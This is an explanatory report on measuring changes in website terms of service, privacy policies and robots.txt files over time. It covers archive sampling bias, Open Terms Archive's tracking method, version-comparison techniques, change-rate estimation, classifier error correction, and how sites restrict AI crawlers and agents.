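Suppose a researcher follows the terms of service of 200 popular and 800 obscure sites. Every year, 30% of the popular sites and 10% of the obscure ones change their terms, so the true share of sites that change is always 14%. In 2024 the archive has usable captures for 90% of both groups. In 2026 it still has them for 90% of the popular sites but only 30% of the obscure ones.

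| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular sites captured | 180 | 180 |
| Popular sites that changed | 54 | 54 |
| Obscure sites captured | 720 | 240 |
| Obscure sites that changed | 72 | 24 |
| Share changed among captured sites | 126 of 900 (14.0%) | 78 of 420 (18.6%) |

The share appears to rise by a third, although the sites behave exactly as before.

One remedy is to keep the failed captures in the denominator and report them as unknown. In 2026, 78 of the 1,000 sites certainly changed and 580 are unknown, so the true share lies between 7.8% and 65.8%. For 2024, the range is 12.6% to 22.6%. The ranges overlap, so the data do not establish a rise, and the 2026 range is too wide to show much else. Counting the unknown sites as unchanged would replace the false rise with a false fall, from 12.6% to 7.8%.

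The researcher could also compare only sites with equal coverage in both years. If the 420 sites captured in 2026 were all captured in 2024 as well, and are typical of their groups, the share is 18.6% in both years and the trend disappears. That share is still too high because popular sites are over-represented in the sample. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes corrects it to 14%, but only because the captured obscure sites in the example resemble the missing ones. If sites block the archive at the same time as they rewrite their terms, weighting by popularity will not recover those changes.

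Hantke and colleagues tried 38 archives and found that combining the usable ones with the Wayback Machine added almost nothing. On a random sample of 5,000 sites from the top million, the Wayback Machine had a reasonably fresh copy of about 55%, while the best of the others had 7%. One apparent alternative was a mirror of the Wayback Machine. Ainsworth and colleagues found that using several archives together supplied 3 to 4 percentage points more of each page's parts, but made the parts less consistent in time.

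Hantke and colleagues instead recommend taking several captures close to each date from the same archive, which would catch many of the missing headers. Researchers should also keep copies of the captures they use, because the same query may later return a different sample. Brunelle and Nelson note in *An Evaluation of Caching Policies for Memento TimeMaps* that an archive's list of captures can shrink when the archive removes or reorganises material.

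An old page may not run in a modern browser as it once did. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a secure page from 2010 that includes an insecure script. The Chromium browser of the time would have loaded the script, but a modern version blocks it, so a researcher who replays the page today sees a failure that visitors in 2010 did not. The paper's tool, WebREC, is a modified version of Chromium that records what the browser fetched, displayed and executed, with a detailed timeline, in a format called .web. Researchers can then consult the recording without running the page again. The paper estimates that 48% of the studies in a 2024 survey of web-crawling research could have used such recordings without any new crawling. But somebody has to make the recording while the page is live, and it preserves only what the site served to that one visitor.

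## Open Terms Archive: continuous tracking and the comparison of versions

Researchers who want evenly spaced captures of a document have to start making them before it changes. Open Terms Archive, a free software project, makes such captures of terms of service, privacy policies and similar documents. Since 2020 it has published datasets of their changes, according to *TOS;DR OTA backend*, a page by NLnet, one of the project's funders.

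Open Terms Archive's *Impact Statistics* describes how a French consumer association used the record to discover that a major online service had deleted a mandatory clause from its terms. The association contacted the company 48 hours after the change, and the clause was back in less than five days. Captures taken every six months would almost certainly have missed both the deletion and the clause's return.

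### From a declaration to a recorded change

A contributor begins by writing a declaration, a short file that gives a document's address and the part of the page to keep. For an invented airline it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Example Air",
  "terms": {
    "Terms of Service": {
      "fetch": "address of the terms page",
      "select": "#terms-text",
      "remove": ".advert"
    }
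  }
}
```

The `select` line holds a CSS selector, a pattern that picks out part of a page by the labels in its code. Here it picks the block labelled "terms-text", and the `remove` line drops any adverts inside it. Selectors can't remove some kinds of noise, so a declaration can also call a filter, a small program that cleans the text. Open Terms Archive's *Filters* gives the example of turning "Updated X days ago" into a fixed date, because the original would change every day. A maintainer reviews each declaration before tracking starts.

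The software then repeats the same steps, which Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* sets out:

1. Fetch the page and store a raw copy, called a snapshot. Most collections do this every 12 hours.
2. Select the declared part of the page and remove the unwanted elements.
3. Apply the filters.
4. Compare the resulting text with the last recorded version. If they differ, publish the new text as a new version, so that anyone can see which words the service added or deleted.

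Open Terms Archive's *Design principles* reports that the project has found services revising a document without updating its "last update" line, so the project dates each change by its own fetches. If every fetch succeeds, the date is accurate to within half a day. By comparison, the archived copies of eBay's robots.txt left a gap of two months.

### Who chooses the documents

In August 2026, Open Terms Archive's *Collections* listed 13 collections with a total of 885 services and 1,904 documents. Two of the collections have closed, which leaves 677 services and 1,594 documents in the other 11. The number of distinct services is probably lower, because several collections cover the same big social media platforms.

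Different groups chose the services in each collection, so the services are not a random sample. Volunteers chose the 380 services in the largest collection. The University of Bremen chose social media companies for one collection and AI companies for another, and other collections came from a consumer association, a dating-privacy group and contractors working for the European Commission. The project's core team concentrates on areas that matter to its mission and its funders, according to Open Terms Archive's *Impact model*. The collections therefore lean towards large consumer services, services used in Europe, and companies that somebody already had reason to watch. If controversial companies revise their terms more often than others, a change rate calculated from these collections would be too high for the web in general. The quality of upkeep also varies, since the maintainers range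 from full-time academics to what the Open Terms Archive dataset page calls "on-and-off volunteers".

Anyone may run the software on their own server with their own list. An operator of AI agents can therefore avoid the selection problem by listing the agents' dependencies, including small suppliers that volunteers have not added.

The location of the server also matters, because some services show different terms to visitors from different countries. Since July 2025 the project has tracked the same 23 very large platforms from Los Angeles, Toronto, Sydney and London, with about 200 documents in each place. If a new clause appears in all four records on the same day, the company probably changed its terms everywhere, but if it appears in only one, the company may have changed a regional version. According to the Open Terms Archive list of collections, the volunteers' collection moved its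 server from London to Dublin on 10 December 2025, so any service that shows British and EU visitors different terms could appear to have changed them that day. Degeling and colleagues had the same problem when they switched from archived copies to their own.

### When the selector breaks

A page redesign can break continuous tracking even if the company's terms have not changed, because the declaration depends on the page's layout.

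Suppose Example Air's designers rename the block "terms-text" to "legal-text", so the selector no longer matches anything. A poorly designed tracker would record two false changes, first storing an empty document, as if the airline had deleted all its terms, and then recording the whole text as new after the repair. Open Terms Archive's software instead records no version and opens a public failure report. This is much better, but a researcher who reads only the versions will see the old text unchanged, possibly for months, and may conclude that the terms haven't changed.

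A selector that matches the wrong part is harder to notice. Suppose the airline splits its terms into two blocks and puts a new ban on AI agents in the second. The selector still finds the first block, so the software reports no failure and the record shows no ban. If the airline also moves ten old clauses into the second block, the record shows ten false deletions. Open Terms Archive's *Choosing selectors* therefore advises contributors to select too much at first and narrow it down later, because people can spot a stray advert in the extracted terms but not a clause that was never extracted. The guide also recommends labels that a person evidently chose, such as `#legal-notice`, over labels that a program probably generated, such as `.dez68h`, because the next redesign is likely to replace the generated ones.

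*Issues*, Open Terms Archive's page of failure reports for the volunteers' collection, gives some idea of why tracking fails. In May 2024 it listed 24 documents that the software could no longer track. The selector had failed for 14 of them, including Booking.com's terms of service. The server refused access to eight, including Lyft's terms, and the pages for the other two had moved. The list included only unresolved reports, so it under-represents failures that are easy to repair. The labels are also not fully reliable, because some services disguise a refusal as a technical error.

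### Why raw copies must be kept

Repairing a selector can make existing text look new. If a declaration extracted sections A and B of a policy but missed C, correcting it makes C appear in the next version as though the company had just written it. Open Terms Archive's *Technical upgrades* describes how the software prevents this. It applies the corrected declaration to the latest raw copy, marks the result as a technical upgrade, and compares the next fetch with that result, so the correction doesn't trigger a false alarm.

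This works only if somebody kept the raw copy, and it can still hide a real change. Suppose the selector fails in March, the airline bans agents in April, and a volunteer repairs the selector in June. The latest raw copy already contains the ban, so the ban first appears in a version marked as technical. A researcher who leaves out all such versions will miss it. To date the ban correctly, someone has to extract the text from each raw copy stored between March and June. *Declarations maintenance* describes how Open Terms Archive supports this by keeping old declarations, each with the date until which it was valid.

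Raw copies also let other people decide for themselves what counts as noise. For example, one common filter strips tracking codes from links, which suits a lawyer but removes data that a study of tracking would need. However, a raw copy contains only what the server sent, so it can't recover a page if access was refused, and it may lack text that scripts add in the browser. According to Open Terms Archive's *Service declaration*, the software by default runs a page's scripts only if the page fails to load without them.

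### Six ways to compare two versions

Suppose Example Air's terms contain this clause: "Automated agents may search for fares. The limit is 60 requests an hour." A researcher could compare two versions of the page in at least six ways.

An exact hash is a short code computed from the whole file, and in practice any alteration produces a different code. Comparing normalised text means checking whether the words are identical after cleaning. A word diff lists the words added and deleted, and a line diff lists the lines. A similarity score expresses the overlap as a percentage. To compare by field, the researcher converts each version into fixed entries, here "search: allowed" and "hourly limit: 60", and compares those. To compare by meaning, a person or a language model judges whether the two versions permit and require the same things.

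The table shows six edits, each applied separately to the original clause. The similarity scores use the 2M/T formula on the cleaned clause alone, and a score of 95% or less counts as a change. The last column assumes a judge who makes no mistakes.

| Edit | Exact hash | Normalised text | Word diff | Similarity score | Fields | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tracking code in a link changes | Changed | Same | Same | 100%: same | Same | Same |
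| "may search" becomes "may not search" | Changed | Changed | 1 word added | 97%: same | Changed | Changed |
| "60" becomes "6" | Changed | Changed | 1 word replaced | 99%: same | Changed | Changed |
| The two sentences swap places | Changed | Changed | 6 words deleted, 6 added | 53%: changed | Same | Same |
| The airline adds "They must identify themselves." | Changed | Changed | 4 words added | 82%: changed | Same | Changed |
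| The airline redefines "automated agents" on another page | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Of the ways to compare versions, an exact hash overstates change the most. Open Terms Archive's *Declaring terms* shows a Facebook document in which a link contained a long code that kept changing, although the link led to the same place. A tracker that relied on hashes could report a new version at nearly every visit. A hash also doesn't show how large a change is. In a study that Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues (2004) later built on, Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina crawled 720,000 web pages every day for four months but kept only a hash of each page, so they could tell that a page had changed but not by how much.

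Here, the similarity score reverses the edits' order of importance. Swapping two sentences changes nothing for an agent but gives a score of 53%, while reversing the permission gives 97%. In a policy of ordinary length, none of the six edits would lower the score to the 95% threshold Amos and colleagues used to count an update.

A word diff finds every change to the wording, but it treats the harmless swap as the largest change. A line diff is cruder. If the clause sits on one line, adding "not" marks all 13 words as deleted and 14 as new. The display of a diff can also hide a change. Open Terms Archive's public record has a formatted view that is easier to read, but the project's *How to navigate history* warns that this view omits changes to links. If the link on "permitted uses" were changed to point to a stricter page, a reader of that view would not see the change.

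Comparison by field ignores the swap and catches both the reversal and the new limit. It misses the duty to identify oneself because nobody had created a field for it, and it will miss any other kind of rule that the researcher did not foresee. A judge of meaning needs no list of fields but can be wrong, so its verdicts need to be tested against hand-checked examples, like those of any other detector. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used language models to classify the terms of 31 very large platforms and search engines. It took the terms from a European Commission database that runs on Open Terms Archive's software, and kept only documents in English because it had validated its classification only for English text.

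The redefinition on another page is a silent change, and all six methods miss it because the wording of the clause stays the same. A declaration can combine several pages into one document, so a contributor who includes the definitions page will see the change there.

The methods work best in sequence. A hash can set aside identical pages with little computation, cleaning removes most of the noise, and a word diff locates the altered words. A person then only has to judge the meaning of the few passages that remain.

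### How often to look

Suppose a page changes at random moments, on average r times a week, and a researcher checks it every d weeks. If we divide the interval between two checks into m small slices, each slice has a chance of about rd/m of containing a change, so the chance that none does is (1 − rd/m)^m. As m grows, this approaches exp(−rd). A check therefore finds at least one change with probability 1 − exp(−rd).

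If a page changes once a week on average, a weekly check finds a change 63% of the time. Several changes between checks count as one, as with half-yearly captures, so over a long period weekly checks miss more than a third of the changes. Checks every 12 hours would miss about 3.5%.

The loss is predictable, so it can be corrected. Cho (2001) derived a correction in *Crawling the Web*, which he and Garcia-Molina later published in a journal. The correction uses the visits that found no change, because those are the only visits for which the true number of changes is known.

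1. Let n be the number of visits and X the number that found a change. The share without a change, (n − X)/n, is an estimate of exp(−rd).
2. Taking logarithms gives r = −ln((n − X)/n) / d.
3. If every visit finds a change, this becomes the logarithm of zero and the estimate is infinite. Cho therefore adds 0.5 to the top and bottom of the fraction: r = −ln((n − X + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) / d. He chose 0.5 because it nearly cancels the remaining error when changes are infrequent compared with visits.

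Suppose 14 of 20 weekly visits find a change. The naive rate is 14/20, or 0.70 changes a week. The corrected rate is −ln(6.5/20.5), or about 1.15, which is almost two-thirds higher.

Twenty visits give only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for 14 in 20 runs from 48% to 85%, which the formula in step 2 converts to a range of about 0.66 to 1.93 changes a week. More visits would narrow this range but would not correct the naive estimate. If changes appeared at 1,400 of 2,000 weekly visits, the naive estimate would still be 0.70, while the corrected estimate would be 1.20 with a much smaller margin of error.

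With 20 visits, the corrected rate also cannot exceed 3.7 changes a week. That is the result when every visit finds a change, whether the page changes every day or every minute. Cho calculates that with 20 visits the estimate stays within about 10% of the true rate, on average, as long as the page changes no more than 3.5 times between visits.

The correction assumes that changes arrive at random and that each page has one constant rate of change. Pooling visits to pages with very different rates violates the second assumption. The first is badly wrong for a page that changes on a schedule. If an airline posts new fare rules every Monday and a researcher checks every Tuesday, the researcher finds a change on all 20 visits. The naive estimate of one change a week is correct, but the correction raises it to 3.7 a week.

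*Microscale Evolution of Web Pages* (Grimes and O'Brien, 2008) tested the assumption that pages change at random and at a constant rate. The researchers, working at Google, fetched 29,000 fast-changing pages every hour. They counted a change when a page's simhash, a fingerprint that is similar for similar pages, differed by at least six bits from that of the previous fetch. Many pages changed at intervals of exactly 24 hours, and changes were rarer at night and at weekends. Nearly 20% of the pages fitted an hourly schedule better than the random model. Few pages matched the random model strictly, but only a small portion departed from it significantly, so the researchers called the case for it "somewhat inconclusive". They had deliberately picked pages that change every day or two, and legal terms may behave differently. The assumption of a constant rate is probably the part that fits legal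 terms least well, since their rate of change was not constant when the GDPR took effect.

The formula also requires that failed visits not be counted as visits that found no change. Suppose the selector broke after the sixteenth visit and the last four visits were logged as "no change". The true count is 14 changes in 16 visits, so the corrected rate is 1.89 a week instead of 1.15. A change that the company reverses before the next visit causes a similar error.

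With a fixed number of visits, visiting too rarely misses changes, and visiting too often covers too short a period to estimate the rate reliably. Cho gives the example of a page that changes once a week and a crawler that can visit it ten times. If the crawler visits every two weeks, the naive estimate is 57% too low on average. If it visits every day, it misses few changes, but the ten days contain only one or two, so the estimate depends mostly on chance. A researcher who does not know the rate in advance can start with a guess and adjust it. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe, 2020) studies estimators that update the rate as new visits are made.

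An operator also has reason to check often because an agent may keep breaking a new rule until somebody notices the rule. If changes are equally likely at any time, the average delay in noticing a change is half the interval between checks, which is six hours for checks every 12 hours and three and a half days for weekly checks. An operator might therefore check a rarely revised contract twice a day to catch changes early, even though monthly captures would be enough to estimate how often it changes.

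## Classifying what a change means: policies from 1996 to 2021 and those of AI companies

A diff shows which words a company added or deleted, but an operator also needs to know what the new words permit, require or forbid. A person can judge this for a few documents, but researchers use a program to classify thousands. A change in the program's accuracy can then look like a change in the documents.

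### Twenty-five years of privacy policies

In *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) traced the data practices that privacy policies described between 1996 and 2021. The texts up to February 2020 come from the Wayback Machine, and the later ones from Wagner's monthly visits to the live sites. After filtering out pages that weren't privacy policies, Wagner had 56,416 distinct English texts from 2,181 sites.

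The labels came from OPP-115, a 2016 collection of 115 website policies. Three legal experts read each policy independently and assigned its passages to ten categories, such as data retention or sharing with third parties. They also recorded details such as the type of data and the purpose of collecting it. Wagner kept the labels that at least two experts agreed on and used them to train 22 classifiers built on the language model BERT. One classifier assigned each passage's category, and the other 21 assigned the details.

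Wagner reports accuracy as F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure that is high only if both are high. The category classifier averaged 80%, with 90% for first-party collection (data collection by the site itself) but only 56% for data retention. Wagner set no minimum for recall but dropped every label with precision below 75%, so most of the reported labels should be right.

This affects findings such as Wagner's report that policies very rarely let users see or edit the profile a site has built of them. In testing, the classifier found only one of six passages that offered this, but all 19 that offered access to account data. Access to profiles may well be rare, but the classifier misses so many of these passages that it would look rare even if it were common.

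The average policy grew from 1,146 words in 2000 to 4,191 in March 2021. By 2021, 94% of policies described first-party collection, but only 67% explained how users could see, correct or delete their data. The share of policies that mentioned giving identifiable data to third parties fell from 61% in 2009 to 48%. Wagner doubts that sharing declined, because more policies left it unclear whether the shared data was identifiable.

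About 20% of sites updated their policy in a typical month between 2005 and 2017, and more than 40% did in mid-2018. Wagner counted any changed sentence as an update, however trivial.

The move from archived to live pages came shortly after California's privacy act, the CCPA, took effect in early 2020, which makes it harder to separate their effects. Between December 2019 and June 2020, policies that mention the act grew by 1,104 words on average, while the others shrank slightly. If live pages had yielded longer texts than archived ones, both groups should have grown, so the new source probably doesn't explain the difference.

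### Labelling every edit to AI companies' policies

Tao and colleagues classified edits instead of whole policies. They studied 11 AI providers from five countries and collected 74 policy versions from nine of them. For Google and Meta, they used only documents specific to AI, because their general policies cover much else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral account for 47 of the 74 versions, so the totals mostly describe those three companies.

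The researchers compared each version with the one before:

1. Split both versions into sentences and ignore exact matches.
2. Pair each remaining old sentence with the most similar unused new one. If their similarity is above 0.5, label the pair "modify". Otherwise, label the old sentence "delete".
3. Label any new sentences left over "add".
4. Have two people assign every edit to a topic.

This produced 3,463 edits, more than 50 per revision. Moving a paragraph within a policy should produce no edits, but moving text to another document looks like a deletion. For example, xAI moved its section on European privacy rights to a separate addendum in February 2025.

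The two annotators chose the same topic for 92.8% of edits. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.92. Kappa equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so chance agreement was about 10%.

Tao and colleagues note that most edits were additions, often in groups, which made them easier to label. Suppose 60 of 100 edits belong to three new sections, and annotators agree on all 60 but on only 33 of the other 40. Raw agreement is 93%. But if each new section required only one decision, the annotators made 43 decisions and agreed on 36 of them, or 84%.

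Text about first-party data collection was edited most often, and sections for particular regions or audiences also changed often. The researchers compared the dates of revisions with those of 18 events. Revisions often coincided with product launches but tended to lag behind regulators' actions. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis for using data one month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section on Europe nearly three months after Ireland's regulator went to court over the training of the Grok model.

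Tao and colleagues treat these matches as correlations, and timing alone is weak evidence here. OpenAI's 22 versions span 52 months, so a new version would follow even an unrelated event within a month about a third of the time. The content of OpenAI's revision is better evidence, because Italy had accused the company of explaining its data use poorly.

### Whole versions or edits?

Classifying whole versions of policies shows what share of them describe a practice at each date, so researchers can compare 2005 with 2020. But it misses changes in wording that leave the label the same. Mistral changed "best practices" to "good practices" in describing how it filtered personal data. OpenAI removed the "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy and later restored it. A topic classifier would probably label the old and new sentences the same way, but a list of edits shows the changes.

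A list of edits doesn't show how common a practice is. If a company's first policy allows it to train models on users' data and that passage never changes, the practice won't appear in the list. Researchers therefore need to label the first version in full and then update the labels with each edit. An operator also has to decide whether an edit affects the agent's task, because a topic label isn't enough to determine that.

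Classifying whole versions can also create false changes. Suppose a company rewords a passage without changing its meaning, and the classifier has an 80% chance of recognising each wording, independently of the other. It would recognise one wording and miss the other in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of such cases, making it look as if the company had adopted or dropped a practice. A person comparing the two wordings side by side would rarely make that mistake.

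### Old labels, new vocabulary

A labelling scheme reflects the period in which it was designed. *Privacy Washing* (2026) points out that OPP-115 has no category for selling data, which became a separate legal matter under the CCPA. OPP-115's annotators put such statements under third-party sharing. If a researcher switched to a newer scheme midway, data sales would seem to begin at the switch. Tao and colleagues had to add a category for model training, which OPP-115 also lacks.

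Searching for fixed words has a similar problem. OpenAI renamed its "California privacy rights" section "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced "CCPA" with "local law" so that the section could cover several states. Someone searching for "CCPA" could wrongly conclude that the section for Californians had been removed.

Wagner acknowledges that classifiers trained on policies from around 2016 may not suit texts from 1996 to 2021. If recall peaks for texts from 2016, a practice that stays equally common will seem to rise until then and decline afterwards. Wagner finds slight declines from 2018 in statements about data security and policy changes. These may be real, but falling recall would produce the same pattern.

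Such losses can be large in legal text. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports that performance fell by 27.9 percentage points when a model trained on pre-war court decisions classified decisions from the full-scale war. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found that models trained on recent decisions did much better on old ones than models trained on old decisions did on recent ones, probably because courts still apply the old laws alongside the new.

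Privacy policies lose content as well as gain it. Mentions of Safe Harbor, an EU–US data agreement that a court struck down in 2015, fell from over 15% of Wagner's policies in early 2016 to 0.7% in 2021. A classifier trained only on recent policies might therefore not recognise such passages. Old labels can still work, however. *PrivPRISM* (2026) trained a classifier on OPP-115 and checked it by hand on 50 mobile game policies, finding recall of 90.9% for first-party collection and 95.4% for third-party sharing.

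### How classifier error imitates drift

Let p be the true share of documents that contain a practice, r the classifier's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of documents without the practice that it wrongly labels. (Specificity is 1 − f.) The observed share is then

q = rp + f(1 − p).

Suppose 20% of documents contain a practice in both periods, and the classifier's specificity stays at 98%. With 70% recall, the observed share is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80, or 15.6%. If recall rises to 90%, perhaps because companies adopt wording that the classifier detects more reliably, the observed share rises to 19.6%. With 1,000 documents in each period, this false rise would be statistically significant by the usual test, and a larger collection would make it look even more certain.

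If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

For the first period, (0.156 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) gives the correct 20%. For the second, the researcher has to use the new recall of 90%, which also gives 20%. Using the old 70% gives 25.9%, so an outdated correction increases the false rise from 4 points to almost 6.

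*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this problem. The company uses a daily sample to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It measures the error rates on a random part of that sample, so the rates apply to the material being counted.

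False positives again distort estimates most when the thing counted is rare. If 1% of sites ban AI agents, a classifier with 90% recall and 98% specificity will flag 2.9% of sites as banning them.

A correct total doesn't prove that a classifier works. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a language model that correctly estimated that 43% of the tweets in a test set were hateful. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but these errors cancelled out. If the true share fell to 20% and the error rates stayed the same, the model's estimate would be 33%.

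Correcting for error also adds uncertainty. Suppose a researcher estimates the first period's error rates from 200 randomly chosen documents labelled by hand, 40 with the practice and 160 without. The corrected share of 20% then has a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 26%. The 200 hand labels alone would give about the same interval, so the classifier adds almost no precision.

A better method uses the same labels to correct the classifier's count. If the classifier missed 12 of the 40 documents that belonged in the category and wrongly included 3 of the 160 that did not, its count was 9 too low in a sample of 200, or 4.5 points. Adding 4.5 to the 15.6% found in all 1,000 documents gives 20.1%, with an interval of about 16% to 24%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains, the method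 relies on choosing the hand-labelled documents at random and needs no assumption about how the classifier errs.

Correction methods do not make up for having few hand labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that these methods reduce false findings but can greatly increase the risk of missing real ones, and it recommends collecting as many expert labels as possible.

### Language models as classifiers

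A language model can label policies from written instructions, without training on labelled examples. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' labels on ten OPP-115 policies. Average precision was 91.4% for third-party sharing and 81.8% for first-party collection. Average recall was 70.8% and 70.9%, so the models missed about 29% of the experts' labels in each category, though the experts also disagreed with one another.

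Changing the instructions can change the result as much as changing the model. When Aryal and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to find contradictions in ten app policies, they got 44 with a short prompt and 19 with a prompt that defined a contradiction. Only four of the 44 and five of the 19 were real. Anyone who switched to the better prompt midway through a study would see reported contradictions fall by more than half, even if the policies had not changed.

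Average scores can hide poor performance on the passages that matter. In *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025), the best models reached an F1 of about 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.5 to 0.7 on passages that contained something to label.

Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), all three models agreed on 78.3% of passages, and at least two agreed on 98.7%, but the kappa between their classifications and the OPP-115 labels was only 0.629.

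Replacing the model during a study is especially risky. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. Switching to a model that is better overall can therefore make many individual documents appear to have changed when they have not.

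Switching classifiers can also change the observed share of a practice. In one of Pinterest's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and its false-positive rate was 6 points higher. If two classifiers of website terms differed by the same amounts, switching to the one with higher recall would raise the observed share of a practice whose true share is 20% by 8.4 points, and more than half of that rise would come from false positives.

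### Keeping the measure constant

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the classifier, including its prompt and settings. This is easiest with a model that researchers can store and run themselves. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that companies may update or retire hosted models without notice. Pinterest keeps the same model version where it can and tests every new version against expert labels.

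Even a frozen classifier can become less accurate as companies change their wording, so researchers also need a random hand-labelled sample from every period. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of changes in English grammar, checked whether a language model's errors clustered in time. One task produced 14 errors spread over ten decades. With so few errors, the check could detect only strong clustering, but the researchers also calculated that correcting all 14 would barely change their results. Human labellers' standards can shift too, so it helps to give them old and new documents mixed together, with the dates hidden.

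If a better classifier becomes available, researchers should run it on all the old captures and replace the whole series, which is possible only if they kept the captures. If that costs too much, they can run both classifiers on the same month's documents. If the old one finds a practice in 15.6% and the new one in 19.6%, the 4-point difference comes from the classifiers. A difference measured in one month is not enough to correct earlier years, because the new classifier may perform differently on older wording.

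## Rules for automated visitors: robots.txt files and terms of service

Some websites publish rules that forbid agents but serve them anyway, while others publish no such rule but refuse to serve agents. An agent may also ignore a rule or never read it. Anyone measuring agents' access to the web therefore needs to record the published rules, the site's responses and the agent's behaviour separately, since each can change while the other two stay the same.

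### Where sites publish their rules

Since the mid-1990s, sites have used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may fetch. It has a fixed address on every site, and it could look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

A visiting program declares a name, called its user agent. GPTBot is a crawler, a program that fetches pages in bulk, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. The example site's operator asks GPTBot to fetch nothing and all other programs to avoid only pages under "/account/". A program that finds its own name in the file follows the rules listed under that name and ignores the general ones.

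A site can use robots.txt to control which programs fetch which pages, but not what they do there. For example, an airline can't use it to let agents read fares but forbid them to buy tickets. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes another file for rules about what agents may do on a page. Terms of service can already express such rules because they are written in ordinary prose.

Terms of service are a contract, which a company may be able to enforce in court, whereas robots.txt is only a request. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the technical standard for robots.txt, which states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

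Robots.txt files are much easier to measure than terms of service. A program can find and interpret a robots.txt file without help, while terms may be at any address and someone has to judge what they forbid. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) collected the terms of popular sites, but about 30% of the sites blocked automated collection, so the researchers opened those sites by hand.

### Restrictions on training data, 2016 to 2024

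*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked robots.txt files and terms of service to measure how much of the text used to train AI models comes from sites that restrict its collection. The researchers drew two samples of sites from three public collections of web text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample combined the 2,000 sites that supply the most text to each collection, about 3,950 sites in all. The other held 10,000 sites chosen at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three. For each site, the researchers searched the Wayback Machine for monthly copies of both documents from January 2016 to April 2024.

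The researchers sorted the robots.txt files into seven levels, from no file to a ban on the whole site. They counted a site's text as restricted if the site fully banned the crawler of at least one organisation on their list, which included OpenAI, Google and the non-profit archive Common Crawl. They used the language model GPT-4o to give each site's terms of service one of five labels: a ban on crawling, a ban on AI use, a ban on both, conditional rules, or no restriction. GPT-4o scored 0.89 for precision and recall on 100 hand-checked sites. These sites came from the random sample, so the score may not hold for the largest sites, where restrictive terms were about three times as common.

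Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text from the largest sites that was restricted by robots.txt rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection. Across the whole collections, the share restricted by robots.txt rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Terms of service restricted 45% to 55% of the text, but that share had grown more gradually.

OpenAI probably triggered the sudden rise in robots.txt bans when it published GPTBot's name in August 2023. Calvano (2025) reports in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that the number of sites with rules for GPTBot went from zero to almost 125,000 that month and 578,000 by November. Before August, sites that objected to OpenAI's crawler had no such name to list, so some of the rise probably reflects objections they already had.

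Listing names also leaves gaps. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compiled 63 names of AI visitors from four sources, and unless a site bans all visitors, it has to list each one it wants to exclude. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites banned "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic did not recognise, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. If a company introduces a new name, the file's general rules cover it until the site adds that name, so the site's policy towards the company changes in effect although the file is the same.

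The two documents often disagreed. Some sites forbade crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt, and others had a restrictive robots.txt but no terms. Imperial and colleagues counted such mismatches on 1,895 popular English-language sites in February 2026:

| | robots.txt has a ban | robots.txt has no ban |
|---|---|---|
| Terms forbid scraping | 501 | 1,024 |
| Terms do not forbid scraping | 101 | 269 |

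Two-thirds of the sites whose terms forbid scraping (automated copying of content) had no matching ban in robots.txt. The researchers left out sites with conditional rules, so the table covers only clear cases. They also counted a ban on a single AI crawler as a ban on scraping, and that definition is too broad for an operator whose agent collects no training data.

### Counting text, sites or visits

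Longpre and colleagues found restrictive terms on 15.7% of randomly chosen sites, but estimated that sites with such terms supply 43% of the text in C4, plus or minus 15 percentage points. The margin is wide because a few very large sites can change the estimate. If a collection has 910 pages from a news archive that bans crawlers and 90 pages from nine small sites that don't, the ban covers 91% of the pages but 10% of the sites.

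The 91% figure is useful for training a model on the collection, and the 10% figure is useful for studying how site owners behave. Neither measures how often a particular agent will encounter the ban. An agent that visits only two of the small sites will never encounter it, while one that sends half its requests to the archive will encounter it half the time. Weighting by text gives little weight to a booking form, which contains few words, and counting by site gives it no more weight than an abandoned blog. Operators should instead weight each site by how much their own agents use it.

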